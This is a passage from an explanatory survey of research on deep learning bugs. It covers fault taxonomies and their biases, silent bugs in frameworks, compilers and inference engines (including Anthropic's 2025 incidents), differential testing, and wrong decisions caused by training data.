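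Islam and colleagues recorded causes and effects separately, but they still defined some causes by their effects. They took most of their root causes from Zhang and colleagues, who had distinguished "incorrect model parameter or structure" from "structure inefficiency". Both categories cover the same mistakes, such as a missing layer. Zhang and colleagues used the first if the program did the wrong thing and the second if it performed poorly. In their 2019 study, Islam and colleagues used the first for mistakes that lead to a crash. Humbatova and colleagues saw no difference in cause and assigned both categories to the same two fault types.

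The table below follows Islam and colleagues' comparison with Zhang and colleagues for all but the last three causes. Islam and colleagues added those three themselves, so the table gives the closest match for them.

| Root cause in Islam and colleagues | Effect they describe | Place in Humbatova and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect model parameter or structure | Crash | Model (suboptimal network structure) or Training (suboptimal settings) |
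| Structure inefficiency | Bad performance | The same two places |
| Unaligned tensor | None given | Tensors and inputs (wrong shape) |
| API misuse | Mostly crash | API (wrong usage) |
| Confusion with the computation model | Bad performance | None, because they excluded tutorials and toy programs |
| API change | Crash | None, because they regarded it as an ordinary programming problem |
| Absence of type checking | Mostly crash | Tensors and inputs (wrong type of input) |
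| Incompatible libraries | None given | None |
| Wrong documentation | None given | None |

Islam and colleagues' list of root causes also has gaps, and these matter more for wrong outputs. The list does not include insufficient training data or wrong labels, either of which can lower accuracy without producing an error message.

Neither scheme has a place for a network that misreads the stop sign because it learned a poor rule for faded signs, even though its developers made no identifiable mistake. If the cause were a wrong loss function or a batch of mislabelled photographs, the taxonomy would class it as a training fault. A library routine that returns wrong sums would fall outside both studies, which cover programs that use libraries and not the libraries themselves.

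### What developers called critical

Humbatova and colleagues then asked 21 other developers about 15 groups of faults. Developers who had encountered a fault also rated its severity and the effort needed to find and fix it. The table starts with the faults that the largest share of developers called critical.

| Fault group | Have met it | Minor | Major | Critical | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
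|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 95% | 6% | 33% | 61% | 6% | 17% | 78% |
| Training process | 68% | 31% | 23% | 46% | 31% | 15% | 54% |
| Loss function | 65% | 15% | 54% | 31% | 23% | 46% | 31% |
| API | 67% | 43% | 29% | 29% | 36% | 43% | 21% |
| Preparation of training data | 86% | 56% | 17% | 28% | 28% | 39% | 33% |
| GPU usage | 52% | 55% | 18% | 27% | 55% | 18% | 27% |
| Validation and testing | 60% | 33% | 42% | 25% | 50% | 17% | 33% |
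| Wrong tensor shape | 67% | 57% | 21% | 21% | 71% | 29% | 0% |
| Model type and properties | 81% | 44% | 44% | 13% | 38% | 44% | 19% |
| Layer properties | 76% | 44% | 44% | 13% | 63% | 31% | 6% |
| Training settings | 86% | 44% | 44% | 11% | 22% | 33% | 44% |
| Wrong input | 62% | 62% | 31% | 8% | 69% | 31% | 0% |
| Activation function | 43% | 33% | 67% | 0% | 67% | 22% | 11% |
| Optimiser | 57% | 75% | 25% | 0% | 58% | 33% | 8% |
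| Missing, redundant or wrong layer | 24% | 60% | 40% | 0% | 60% | 40% | 0% |

Most of the developers who rated wrong tensor shapes called them minor, and none reported high effort. These faults often crash a program, so the ratings suggest that crashes, the most common effect, are not the most severe. For bad training data, which often produces no error message, 61% chose a rating of critical.

The severity of a fault also doesn't always match the effort needed to fix it. An activation function is the formula that a unit in the network applies to the weighted sum of its inputs before passing the result on. Two-thirds of those who had chosen a wrong activation function called the fault major, and the same share found it easy to fix.

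The samples are small, though. Only five people had met a missing, redundant or wrong layer, so the 60% in that row is three people. The developers also rated whole groups of faults from memory, and a group such as "loss function" contains both trivial and disastrous mistakes. When they chose "critical", they may have been thinking mostly of lost working time rather than of a passenger in a car that misreads signs. A later study of silent bugs in frameworks used its own impact scale.

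### From 12% to 39%

Morovati and colleagues studied working software in which a trained model is one component among several. They began with 447,948 GitHub repositories that used TensorFlow, Keras or PyTorch and narrowed them to 40 such systems, including a speech-to-text engine and a simulator for drones and cars. From these they sampled 386 closed issues and accepted fixes. They found that 158 were not real bugs, 119 affected only other parts of the software and 109 affected the machine learning component.

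Of the 109 machine learning bugs, 52.2% caused a crash and 39.4% caused incorrect functionality. Morovati and colleagues compare the 39.4% with the 12% in the 2019 study and suggest that the growing use of machine learning in software may explain the increase. The increase can't be due to chance, since 12% is well below the 95% confidence interval around 39.4%, which runs from about 30% to 49%.

But the 12% comes from questions on a help forum, while the 39.4% comes from repairs to working systems. Islam and colleagues had already found 42% for Torch and 59% for Theano in GitHub commits, so the 39.4% may reflect where Morovati and colleagues looked more than any change between 2019 and 2022.

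The nine root causes in the 2019 study also fitted these bugs badly, and Morovati and colleagues could not assign 72.5% of the bugs to any of them. They classified most of the unassigned bugs with categories from research on bugs inside TensorFlow, and the largest group was logic errors, such as steps in the wrong order. The taxonomy by Humbatova and colleagues fitted better, with more than half of the bugs classed as training faults and only nine falling outside its five branches. Those nine concerned later stages, such as saving and loading a trained model, deploying it or monitoring it. A car that loads its list of sign names in the wrong order would have a fault of this kind.

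In a trial with 20 bugs, the labellers' agreement was 84.9% for symptoms but 30% for root causes, although discussion later raised both figures. This is one argument for recording symptoms even in a catalogue that sorts bugs by cause.

Morovati and colleagues also found that repairs to the machine learning component took more commits, changed lines and collaborators than repairs elsewhere in the system, but the time from opening to closing an issue did not differ significantly. They conclude that machine learning components are more error-prone, because these components accounted for 48% of the real bugs but take only about 10% of development time. They took the 10% figure from another source and did not measure it in these 40 systems.

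### Ten issues out of 849

The most recent of these catalogues covers software that splits the training or use of a model across many chips, as large language models require. In *A Comprehensive Study of Bugs in Modern Distributed Deep Learning Systems*, Ma, Zhan and colleagues (2025) sorted 849 GitHub issues about three such frameworks, DeepSpeed, Megatron-LM and Colossal-AI. They identified 34 symptoms and grouped them by the stage of work at which they appear.

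About a quarter of the 849 issues arose when users installed or imported the software, and half arose during training and evaluation. Another 10.1% arose during inference, when a finished model computes answers. Of these, 11.6% (about ten issues) concerned inconsistent outputs, often because the software had divided one of the model's arrays among several chips and the chips' calculations diverged.

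The number of wrong outputs in the data is probably higher, but the categories don't separate them from other problems. The largest group in the training stage, "unexpected performance", includes slow training as well as numerical errors and malformed intermediate results.

The selection rules also affect which wrong outputs are counted. Ma and colleagues kept only closed issues that were labelled "bug" and had at least one comment. They excluded reports too vague to reproduce and problems that the framework's developers solved by changing the framework. A report that a model's answers seem slightly worse on eight chips than on one can easily be excluded as too vague. If the cause is a wrong calculation in the framework, the issue is also excluded once the developers fix it there.

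### Can anyone run these bugs again?

Researchers test fault-finding tools such as DeepLocalize on benchmarks, which are collections of faulty programs that each come with a repaired version. Morovati, Nikanjam and colleagues (2023), in *Bugs in machine learning-based systems*, set out to build a benchmark called defect4ML from 1,777 GitHub bugs and 1,296 Stack Overflow posts about TensorFlow and Keras. They could reproduce 62 of the bugs from GitHub (3.5%) and 38 of those from Stack Overflow (2.9%). Many of the others relied on outdated versions of Python or lacked the data or the list of libraries needed to run them.

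One bug in the collection is in a small network that should learn the logical operation XOR, which is true if exactly one of two inputs is true. The network's last layer has the wrong activation function. Throughout training, the measured error doesn't change and accuracy stays near 66%, but the developer sees no message about a problem.

Accuracy varies from run to run, so a test for such a bug can't check for one correct number. Morovati and colleagues therefore run the faulty and repaired versions several times, usually ten, and compare the averages. The original developers had rarely written a test that could confirm a repair. Ten of the GitHub bugs had such a test, and none of the Stack Overflow bugs did.

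Jahangirova, Humbatova and colleagues (2024), in *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks*, checked defect4ML and four other benchmarks against their sources. In the October 2026 revision, they started with 490 faults and found 305 suitable for analysis. They counted a fault as realistic if it met four conditions: the faulty code matched the original report, the repair matched the one in the report, the training data were the same, and those data were realistic. Of the 305 faults, 47 (15.4%) met all four.

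Some of the mismatches change the problem completely. In one Stack Overflow post, a model for predicting the toxicity of chemicals returned zero whenever the right answer was negative, because the activation function in its last layer could not produce negative numbers. The benchmark's creators did not have the original data, so they took the list of right answers the developer had posted to illustrate the error, arranged it in eight columns and trained the model on that.

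In another post, a digit classifier was right only 10% of the time because the developer had rescaled the training labels instead of the test data. Correcting this raised accuracy to 95%. The benchmark's repair also changed two activation functions and the number of examples per training step, so a tool that found only the real mistake would appear to have missed part of the fault.

Jahangirova and colleagues then ran the faulty and repaired versions 20 times each. They waived the conditions on training data for faults about array shapes, which gave them 90 candidates, and they reproduced 49. If a fault lowered accuracy, the repair had to produce a statistically significant improvement, and the repaired program's worst run had to be at least as good as the faulty program's best run.

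Defect4ML did best on realism, with 29 faults that met all four conditions, but only 12 could be reproduced. For nine others, the difference between the faulty and repaired versions was not statistically significant, and in two cases the repaired version did worse. Some repairs that developers reported as successful may have appeared to work only because of chance variation between training runs.

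At least 29 of the 49 reproduced faults were shape errors, which produce an error message. Crashes are much easier to confirm than wrong outputs, so a benchmark that keeps only the faults its creators can reproduce will tend to leave out those that cause wrong outputs. Tools that inject bugs could fill some gaps, but the one the audit considered could fully imitate only 20% of the 305 faults.

### Who files a report?

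All of these percentages cover only bugs that someone noticed, described in public and found a solution to, and that researchers then understood. Unlike a crash, which is obvious, a wrong output gets noticed only if someone suspects that it is wrong.

The later filters also favour posts about bugs that produce error messages. A developer can paste an error message into a question, and others with the same message can find the post and vote for it. A developer whose model reaches 88% accuracy instead of the expected 92% may not know whether there is a bug. If nobody finds the cause, the post has no accepted answer, and most of these studies exclude it.

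A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Let o be the share of wrong-output bugs in a catalogue, and suppose that any other bug is k times as likely to get into it. The true share is then

o / (o + (1 − o)/k).

The share in Islam and colleagues' Stack Overflow data is roughly 30%, but the true share would be 56% if k is 3 and 81% if k is 10. None of these studies estimated k, so these figures only illustrate the problem.

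The interviews by Humbatova and colleagues provide the best evidence that k is above 1. The table shows how often five of the fault types appeared in each source.

| Fault type | Stack Overflow and GitHub | Interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Tensor with the wrong shape | 21 | 5 |
| Layer input with the wrong shape | 16 | 2 |
| Suboptimal network structure | 1 | 15 |
| Not enough training data | 0 | 14 |
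| Wrong labels for training data | 1 | 12 |

The first two often produce an error message, and the last three usually don't. However, the interviews have their own bias, because after an open question the interviewers asked specifically about training data, model structure and loss functions, which may have brought such faults to mind.

Some crashes also go unreported, because a developer who reads "file not found" and corrects the path in a minute has no reason to tell anyone. This makes k smaller and means that the crashes on Stack Overflow are unusually puzzling.

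The people who ask for help aren't typical developers either. Humbatova and colleagues interviewed several of the most active answerers on Stack Overflow, and all of them thought its questions did not fully represent the problems of real projects. One called the forum and professional work "two worlds, completely different worlds". Another said many questions came from beginners who don't understand the documentation.

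Faults can also be missing from GitHub. In the first version of their audit, Jahangirova and colleagues found that 84% of the benchmark faults came from Stack Overflow, whereas researchers who study conventional software mostly use GitHub. Their explanation is that developers of deep learning models often commit their code only once a model performs well, so the commit history leaves out the faults they corrected along the way. To record those faults, researchers would have to observe developers at work, which Jahangirova and colleagues recommend but describe as very expensive.

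Even a complete record of developers' mistakes would omit some wrong outputs. Jahangirova and colleagues borrow the idea of functional insufficiency from ISO 21448, but they count an inadequate model as faulty only if a human error during development or training caused it. If a sign reader fails in snow although its developers did everything anyone could reasonably ask, it has no fault by this definition, so the study could not have collected one.

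## How does the software beneath a model produce wrong outputs silently?

Islam, Humbatova and their colleagues studied mistakes in programs that use a framework. Even a program without such mistakes can give wrong answers, because the framework itself and any software between it and the chip can also have bugs.

When a program calls the function that trains a network, the framework turns the call into a long series of operations on arrays. A compiler may rewrite these operations to make them faster, for example by merging two into one. Each operation then runs as a kernel, a small program written for one type of chip. Companies usually run finished language models on an inference engine, which groups requests from many users and stores intermediate results to avoid recomputing them. Much of this software replaces a simple calculation with a faster one that should give the same result.

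The program usually keeps running when the software beneath the model returns a wrong result. In the sign reader, the code that picks the highest score runs the same way whether the scores are right or wrong. The developer may also look for the cause in the wrong place, since users who see no error message may assume the mistake is in their own code, as Tambon, Nikanjam and colleagues (2021) point out in *Silent Bugs in Deep Learning Frameworks*.

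### Silent bugs in Keras

Tambon and colleagues studied Keras, the part of TensorFlow that most TensorFlow users call directly. They collected 1,168 closed issues labelled as Keras bugs in TensorFlow's GitHub repository, and three of the researchers independently read every issue. They kept an issue if the framework's developers had acknowledged the bug, someone could reproduce it, it did not stop the program, and a later version no longer had it. That left 77 silent bugs, which they sorted into seven scenarios by what happened in the user's program.

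| Scenario | Share of the 77 bugs | Example | Impact level of the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong calculation | 29.9% | Keras reports a wrong mean loss if the last batch is smaller than the others | 2 |
| Wrong parameter setting | 20.8% | The developer sets the learning rate to zero, but training keeps changing the model | 3 |
| Wrong displayed message | 19.5% | A progress bar fills the screen with equals signs | 1 |
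| Wrong save/reload | 13.0% | Reported accuracy falls from 100% to 50% after reloading | 4 |
| Wrong resulting shape | 7.8% | Keras reports the wrong shape for a layer's output | 2 |
| Performance degradation | 5.2% | Repeated evaluation takes up 1,508 MB of memory instead of 176 MB | 3 |
| Wrong resulting structure | 3.9% | The model contains a duplicate layer | 2 |

A silent bug therefore need not produce a wrong output. About a fifth of these bugs affected only what Keras displayed, and a few made it slow or wasteful. To separate trivial bugs from serious ones, Tambon and colleagues gave each bug one of four impact levels:

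1. Interface: the bug affects what the screen looks like, with little or no effect on the information the user gets.
2. Model's information: Keras reports something false about the model, such as its loss, but the model works as before.
3. Model's operation: the bug changes the model's inner workings, such as its settings or speed, with little or no change in its outputs.
4. Model's result: the model's outcomes are completely different from what they should be.

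A bug at a higher level can also have the effects of the lower levels. Thirteen of the wrong-calculation bugs and six of the save/reload bugs reached level 4.

The mean-loss bug is a level 2 case. Keras processes examples in batches, and a user evaluated three examples in batches of two. Suppose the first batch has a mean loss of 10 and the second, with only one example, has a loss of 9. Keras would average the two batches as if they were the same size and report (10 + 9)/2 = 9.5. The correct mean is (2 × 10 + 1 × 9)/3, or about 9.67. Training used the correct losses, so the bug did not affect the model.

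The same bug is much harder to see in ordinary use. With 10,000 examples in batches of 32, the last batch contains 16 examples, and each of them counts twice as much as it should. This hardly changes the average over all 10,000 losses.

### A perfect network with 50% accuracy

The save/reload bug looks far more serious. A user trained a tiny network to sort four points into two classes, and it reached 100% accuracy with zero loss. When the user saved the network, immediately reloaded it and tested it on the same four points, Keras reported 50% accuracy. Tambon and colleagues attribute the drop to weights that changed during reloading. They rated the bug at level 4 because anyone who used the reloaded model without checking it would get mostly wrong predictions.

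The user's printout suggests a different explanation, because the loss was still zero after reloading. The loss in this program is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the right class, so an average loss of zero means that the network gave the right class a probability of practically 1 for all four points. Such a network would classify all four correctly, so the reported loss and accuracy can't both be right.

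If the loss was right, the weights survived and Keras calculated the accuracy wrongly. The bug would then be level 2, because it gave the user false information about a model that still worked. Keras could get exactly 50% by comparing the class label with each of the network's two outputs. For a point in class 0, a perfect network outputs 1 for the first class and 0 for the second, so the label 0 matches one output of the two. For a point in class 1, the outputs are 0 and 1, and the label 1 again matches one of them.

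The impact level therefore depends on both the symptom and the diagnosis, and diagnoses of silent bugs are often incomplete. Tambon and colleagues could identify the code change that fixed the bug for only 29 of the 77 bugs. Most of the others disappeared in a later version without a precise explanation.

### What users thought of the scale

Tambon and colleagues then sent a survey to 4,187 email addresses, posted it on two Reddit forums, and received 103 answers. Of the respondents, 72.8% considered silent bugs more problematic than bugs that stop a program or show an error, and 75.8% agreed that the impact scale was relevant. Few of the people invited took part, and those affected by a silent bug may have been more willing to answer.

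Some respondents wanted to merge levels 3 and 4. One argued that a bad learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, can make training unstable and so affect the outputs more than slightly. An example from the study supports this objection. In one user's program, the only trainable number was about 0.90 when the user set the learning rate to zero. The number should then have stopped changing, but Keras ignored the new setting, and ten steps later the number was about 0.005. Tambon and colleagues rated this bug at level 3. They kept the two levels separate because a wrong setting sometimes has little effect on the outcome. They advise judging each bug individually, but the same bug can then be at level 3 in one user's program and at level 4 in another's.

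They also report that their levels agree with the respondents' views, with a rank correlation of 0.51 across the seven scenarios. This is weak support, because a correlation of that size is not statistically significant with seven scenarios. The respondents' score also averaged their ratings of how severe a bug is, how hard it is to diagnose and how hard it is to fix.

The scale measures how far a bug reaches into the model, not how it affects people who rely on the model. A bug that ruins a song recommender is at level 4, while the mean-loss bug stays at level 2 even if a hospital uses the reported loss to choose between two cancer-detection models. The scale also does not account for how many programs a bug affects or for how long.

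### A compiler that loses track of memory

The Keras bugs date from 2021 or earlier. Many developers now also use torch.compile, a compiler that speeds up PyTorch models by recording a program's operations as a graph, optimizing the graph and generating code for a particular chip. *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 296 issues that PyTorch's developers had marked as high priority between April 2024 and April 2025. Of these, 138 concerned the compiler, and in 57 of those the compiled model silently gave wrong outputs. These 57 made up 19.2% of all the high-priority issues, almost the same share as crashes of compiled programs (19.57%).

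Wrong outputs made up 41.3% of the high-priority compiler issues, compared with 26.3% of the bugs in an earlier study of other deep learning compilers. Li and colleagues take the difference as a sign that the problem is especially serious in torch.compile. But the earlier study counted bugs of every priority, so the difference may arise because developers are more likely to mark wrong outputs as high-priority.

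Li and colleagues then analysed 116 confirmed bugs of this kind. The largest group, at 21.6%, involved operations that overwrite an array instead of making a new one. Suppose a program stores a picture under the name a, and b is another name for its top row. The program doubles every value in a and then reads b, which should give the doubled values. If the compiler fails to record that both names refer to the same memory, it may treat b as unchanged and move the read before the doubling, so the program gets the old values. The developer's code is correct and gives the right answer when run without the compiler.

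Another group of bugs comes from reusing compiled code. The compiler keeps the code it has generated and checks certain conditions, called guards, before reusing it. In one case a guard was missing, so if a developer ran the model once without the step that calculates how to change the weights, the model stopped learning. Li and colleagues report that one such compiler bug kept the language model OLMo from converging during training, which drastically reduced its performance.

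### Copies that drifted apart

Training a large model takes weeks or months on hundreds of chips, so a wrong calculation can waste a great deal of work before anyone notices. *Training with Confidence* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) collects 88 silent training errors with known causes. Developers' own code caused 32% of them. The rest came from frameworks (32%), mathematical operations (12%), hardware (12%), compilers (8%) and other factors (4%). These shares do not show how common each cause is in practice, because the researchers deliberately selected well-documented cases.

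The main example is BLOOM-176B, a language model trained in 2022 on 384 graphics chips for three and a half months. The developers split most layers across several chips but copied some small layers in full to each chip, and these copies had to stay identical. A library called DeepSpeed limited the size of each weight update, a common precaution called gradient clipping, but a bug applied the limit to the copied layers only on the first chip. If the limit was 1 and the calculated update was 5, the first chip's copy would change by 1 and the others by 5.

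The copies of the model diverged for ten days. Loss and accuracy looked normal, and the developers found the problem only while investigating a different error. Otherwise, it would have appeared when they merged the copies into one finished model. Repairing the damage took another nine days. Jiang and colleagues reproduced the bug in a small language model and found that merging the copies raised test loss by 2.7% after 2,000 training steps and by 4.7% after 4,000.

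Their tool, TrainCheck, looks for such problems by checking rules while a program trains. It derives the rules from records of other training programs that work correctly, such as the examples published with a framework. One rule is that copies of the same layer on different chips must have equal weights. In the reproduction of the BLOOM bug, the faulty limit took effect in the second training step and TrainCheck reported it in the third.

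TrainCheck detected 18 of 20 reproduced errors within one step of the fault taking effect. Methods that watch the loss, accuracy and similar measurements together detected two, both in models that had stopped learning. TrainCheck detected more because it checks rules that are either satisfied or broken, such as that two copies must be equal, whereas accuracy varies by chance, so a small drop is weak evidence of a fault. A broken rule also helps the developer locate the fault, and TrainCheck reported the exact cause in ten of the 18 cases.

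The approach does not cover poor choices, such as an unsuitable learning rate, because no exact rule forbids them. TrainCheck also missed two programming errors. In one, training ended too early because the number of steps was miscalculated, and in the other, the framework saved an incorrect copy of the model. TrainCheck found six previously unknown bugs, which Jiang and colleagues call silent. Three of these eventually made a program hang or display an error, so they are not silent in the stricter sense that Tambon and colleagues use.

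### The same weights on another engine

The same trained weights can give good answers in one inference engine and bad ones in another. *EKKA* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied 70 resolved silent errors in vLLM and SGLang, two popular inference engines for language models. The most common symptom, at 43.8%, was accuracy regression, where the answers look reasonable but the model scores worse on standard tests. In other cases the model produced gibberish, gave different answers to identical inputs, or returned data in a format that other programs could not read.

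One error in the vLLM engine affected Google's Gemma 3 model. Language models use a mechanism called attention, which lets each word draw on earlier words. In some of Gemma 3's layers, attention covers only a window of recent words, while other layers can use the whole text. vLLM applied the window to every layer. Accuracy on Hellaswag, a test of everyday reasoning, fell by nearly 30%, and developers spent months on wrong diagnoses.

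Gu and colleagues give an example of such an answer. The model has to calculate the total cost of a food order with a 20% delivery fee and a $5 tip. With a reference program, it correctly adds $15, $3 and $2 to get $20, then adds the fee and the tip and answers $29. With the faulty engine, it finds the same three prices but adds 15 + 15 + 15 and answers $100. A user would probably conclude that the model is bad at arithmetic.

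The causes were spread across the whole engine. The software that manages requests accounted for 30.6%, mistakes in the engine's own version of the model for 25.5%, and kernels for 24.5%. These percentages can't be shares of 70 errors, since 21 errors would be 30.0% and 22 would be 31.4%, so some errors probably have more than one label.

The remaining 19.4% came from numerical precision alone. The engine followed the right formula but rounded so coarsely that the model's answers changed. These cases are hard to classify under the computation criterion, which counts a wrong output as a defect only if the software did the arithmetic incorrectly. Whether they are defects depends on how much rounding someone has agreed to accept.

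### Three bugs at once

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude language models, had several silent bugs in its service in August and September 2025. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) summarizes the company's account of them:

- A routing error sent some requests for the model Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers. *A postmortem of three recent issues*, an unofficial summary, adds that these servers were set up for much longer texts. The error affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests from August 5, and 16% in the worst hour on August 31, after a change in how Anthropic distributed its traffic.
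- A wrong setting on servers with Google's TPU chips corrupted the output of three models, starting on August 25.
- A hidden bug in the compiler for these chips affected the model Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. A language model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. It scores the possible next tokens, and the software then selects a few with the highest scores. The compiler mistranslated a fast, approximate version of this selection.

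The 16% is the share of requests that were misrouted, and a misrouted request could still get a good answer. Anthropic also runs Claude on three types of chip, so two people who asked the same question at the same time could get answers from different hardware and code. The company said the bugs "created a confusing mix of reports that didn't point to any single cause".

*Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic's public incident log, says the first bug affected Sonnet 4 for a month, from August 5 to September 4, and credits detailed user reports with helping to isolate the bugs. On September 9 the company announced that it had found and resolved two issues, but its full account eight days later described three. Anthropic promised to run more sensitive quality tests in more places. According to InfoQ, the programmer Mike Hearn objected that Anthropic seemed to have no automated test for the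 compiler bug, only a script that printed the outputs for someone to read.

In April 2026 Anthropic again investigated complaints that Claude had become worse. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in products built on the models, including the programming tool Claude Code. The software that runs the models was working properly this time.

### Chips that miscalculate

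Engineers call a chip's unreported miscalculations silent data corruption. The problem can begin as a chip ages, and it may occur only with particular numbers, so a chip can pass a general test and still spoil a training run. Error-correcting memory repairs values that change in storage, but it does not detect arithmetic errors.

The hardware errors that Jiang and colleagues collected were usually broader, with faulty devices or the drivers that control them corrupting memory or disrupting communication between chips. In one case, a faulty driver lost data that one graphics chip was sending to another.

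### Running the same computation twice

Testers usually look for all these errors with differential testing, in which they run the same computation in two ways and compare the results. They can compare two frameworks, two versions of one framework, two types of chip, or a model with and without a compiler. As with a metamorphic relation, they don't need to know the right answer.

But a small difference does not prove a bug, because the order of additions affects rounding. Suppose a chip keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. From left to right, 1,000 + 4 gives 1,004, which the chip rounds to 1,000. The same happens with the second 4, so the result is 1,000. If the chip adds the two small numbers first, it gets 1,000 + 8 = 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. Real chips keep more digits, but a model performs billions of such operations, and fast kernels often change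 their order.

Gu and colleagues set the tolerance by measuring how much rounding affects a reference program that they trust. They run the reference once with high precision, giving output F, and once with the low precision used in practice, giving L. The engine under test gives output T. For each component of the model, they calculate

R = ‖T − F‖ / ‖L − F‖,

where the bars stand for the overall size of the difference between two arrays. (They add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) If F is 4.1000, L is 4.1020 and T is 4.0985, then R is 0.0015/0.0020 = 0.75, and the engine is no further off than ordinary rounding would explain. If T is 4.2000, R is 50.

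Their tool, EKKA, looks for the first component after which R stays above 1.5. R was at most 1.41 for 99% of the correct components measured, and ranged from 3.13 to about 1,094 for the faulty ones. EKKA uses a language model to match the corresponding parts of the two programs, and it lists up to three components that may be faulty. In tests on 17 known errors, the list included the faulty component in 80% of single runs. A diagnosis cost about $30. The method needs a correct reference and an error that appears every time, so it is poorly suited to faulty chips or to bugs that depend on the timing of requests.

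A comparison also misses any bug that both sides share. The mean-loss bug would give 9.5 on any chip, so comparing chips would not reveal it, and neither would comparing two versions of Keras that both contain it. A tester could have caught it by checking the metamorphic relation that a fixed model's mean loss should not depend on the batch size. Batches of one or three examples gave 9.67, while batches of two gave 9.5.

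In *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) provide evidence of how much simple comparisons miss. They extended the scenarios of Tambon and colleagues to nine categories and built TransFuzz, a tool that found 31 new silent bugs in PyTorch. In the table, "eager" means that PyTorch runs each operation as soon as the program reaches it, and "JIT" refers to an older way of compiling a model.

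| Category | New bugs found | Is there a general check? |
|---|---|---|
| Eager and compiled versions differ | 1 | Only for numerical differences |
| Eager and JIT versions differ | 1 | Only for numerical differences |
| Processor and graphics chip differ | 1 | Only for numerical differences |
| Wrong gradient | 1 | Yes |
| Wrong outputs | 4 | No |
| Wrong save/reload | 1 | No |
| Wrong displayed message | 7 | No |
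| Performance degradation | 1 | No |
| Functionality not working as expected | 14 | No |

Of the 31 bugs, 23 had been in PyTorch for more than three years, and comparing CPU and GPU outputs would have missed 30. The share missed among all silent bugs is probably lower, because earlier tools had already used such comparisons and developers had probably fixed many of the bugs they can reveal. Li and colleagues report a less biased figure for the PyTorch compiler, where five existing testing tools together detected 33.8% of the known wrong-output bugs in their benchmark.

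TransFuzz uses a language model to extract the faulty function, the conditions that triggered the bug and the check that revealed it from old bug reports. The model then adapts these to functions that do similar work, but the adapted check can be wrong. In one old report, a compiled program gave different results for a multiplication when the two numbers were swapped. TransFuzz applied the same check to a function that calculates remainders and raised a false alarm. Remainders do depend on the order of the numbers, since 7 divided by 3 leaves 1 while 3 divided by 7 leaves 3.

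TransFuzz discarded this alarm in a second stage, which reviews each alarm before reporting it. This stage also uses a language model, and Zhang and colleagues found that just asking the model whether an alarm was a real bug hardly helped. In their test set, 28.2% of all alarms were real, compared with 30.8% of those the model classified as real. They therefore have the model first work out from the old report why PyTorch's developers considered the original behaviour a bug, and then judge whether the same reason applies to the new function.

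## How are wrong decisions described when no line of code is at fault?

A system that reads road signs can label a stop sign "speed limit" even when the framework, compiler and chips all work correctly. The developer then can't identify a faulty file and line, as in an ordinary bug report, and can only describe the inputs on which the system fails, such as "stop signs at least half covered in snow". Writing this description doesn't require knowing the cause, but the repair depends on the cause, and there are at least five kinds of cause.

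### Children, crops and old bug reports

Training data can be wrong or incomplete. In *Towards Understanding the Impact of Data Bugs on Deep Learning Models*, Shah, Rahman and Khomh (2024) give the example of a network that looks for security holes in code. If annotators labelled some vulnerable functions as safe, the network learns to classify similar functions as safe. The paper cites earlier work that found up to 70% of the labels to be wrong in some hand-labelled collections. If 70% of the labels in a test set were wrong, a network that classified every example correctly would score 30%.

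A network can also rely on a misleading cue when its training labels are correct. *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate* (Roberts, Driggs and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 61 papers on models built in 2020 to detect COVID-19 in chest scans. Sixteen of them took their examples of patients without COVID-19 from the same public collection, which contained only children aged one to five. The COVID-19 patients were adults, so a network could separate the groups by the size of the ribcage. MIT Technology Review (2021) wrote that the models "learned to identify kids, not covid", but Roberts and colleagues call this only likely, since they assessed papers and did not run the models.

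An ordinary accuracy test can't reveal such a cue if the test scans come from the same sources as the training scans, as they did in 47 of the 61 papers. A network that only recognizes adults would score 100% on that test and then diagnose COVID-19 in every healthy adult at a hospital. In an experiment that Roberts and colleagues cite, a network could still identify which collection a scan came from using pictures with the lungs removed, and it predicted COVID-19 with an AUC of 0.68. AUC is the chance that a random sick patient gets a higher score than a random healthy one, so guessing gives 0.5. The review found none of the models fit for clinical use.

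A model can make wrong decisions when conditions differ from those in its training data. Researchers had evaluated most methods for detecting duplicate bug reports only on reports from before February 2014. Shah and colleagues cite a study that found the methods did significantly worse on newer reports. They call this concept drift, but a fall in accuracy alone doesn't show that the right answers changed. The newer reports may have covered unfamiliar topics.

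Some inputs are ambiguous even to people. The images in SVHN, a collection of digits cropped from photographs of house numbers, have low resolution, and some include part of a neighbouring digit. If an image could show a 1 or a 7, calling either answer a failure is arbitrary.

Finally, someone can deliberately alter an input to make an adversarial example. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, changed small photographs by at most 8 brightness levels out of 255 at any point. With the usual method, 99.6% of attempts made a network give the wrong label Nakkiran had chosen, such as "plane" for a dog.

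These causes can overlap. The COVID-19 models were trained without scans of healthy adults, relied on age as a cue and would have been used in hospitals on patients unlike those in their training data. Adding scans of healthy adults would address all three problems. The cause matters more for the snow-covered stop sign, because new photographs help if the training data contained no snow, but not if the snow hides so much of the sign that drivers can't read it either.

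### Tests without an answer key

Labelling photographs is expensive, so testers look for failures that they can detect without labels. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, do this by comparing several networks built for the same task. Their tool works as follows:

1. It takes an unlabelled picture that all the networks put in the same class, such as "stop".
2. It picks one of the networks at random.
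3. It calculates how changes to the pixels would affect each network's output. It then changes the picture slightly so as to lower the chosen network's score for "stop" while keeping the other scores high.
4. It allows only changes of a realistic kind, such as making the whole picture darker.
5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 until the chosen network disagrees with the others.

In step 3, the tool tries to increase

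(sum of the other networks' probabilities for "stop") − λ₁ × (the chosen network's probability for "stop") + λ₂ × (the output of one inactive neuron),

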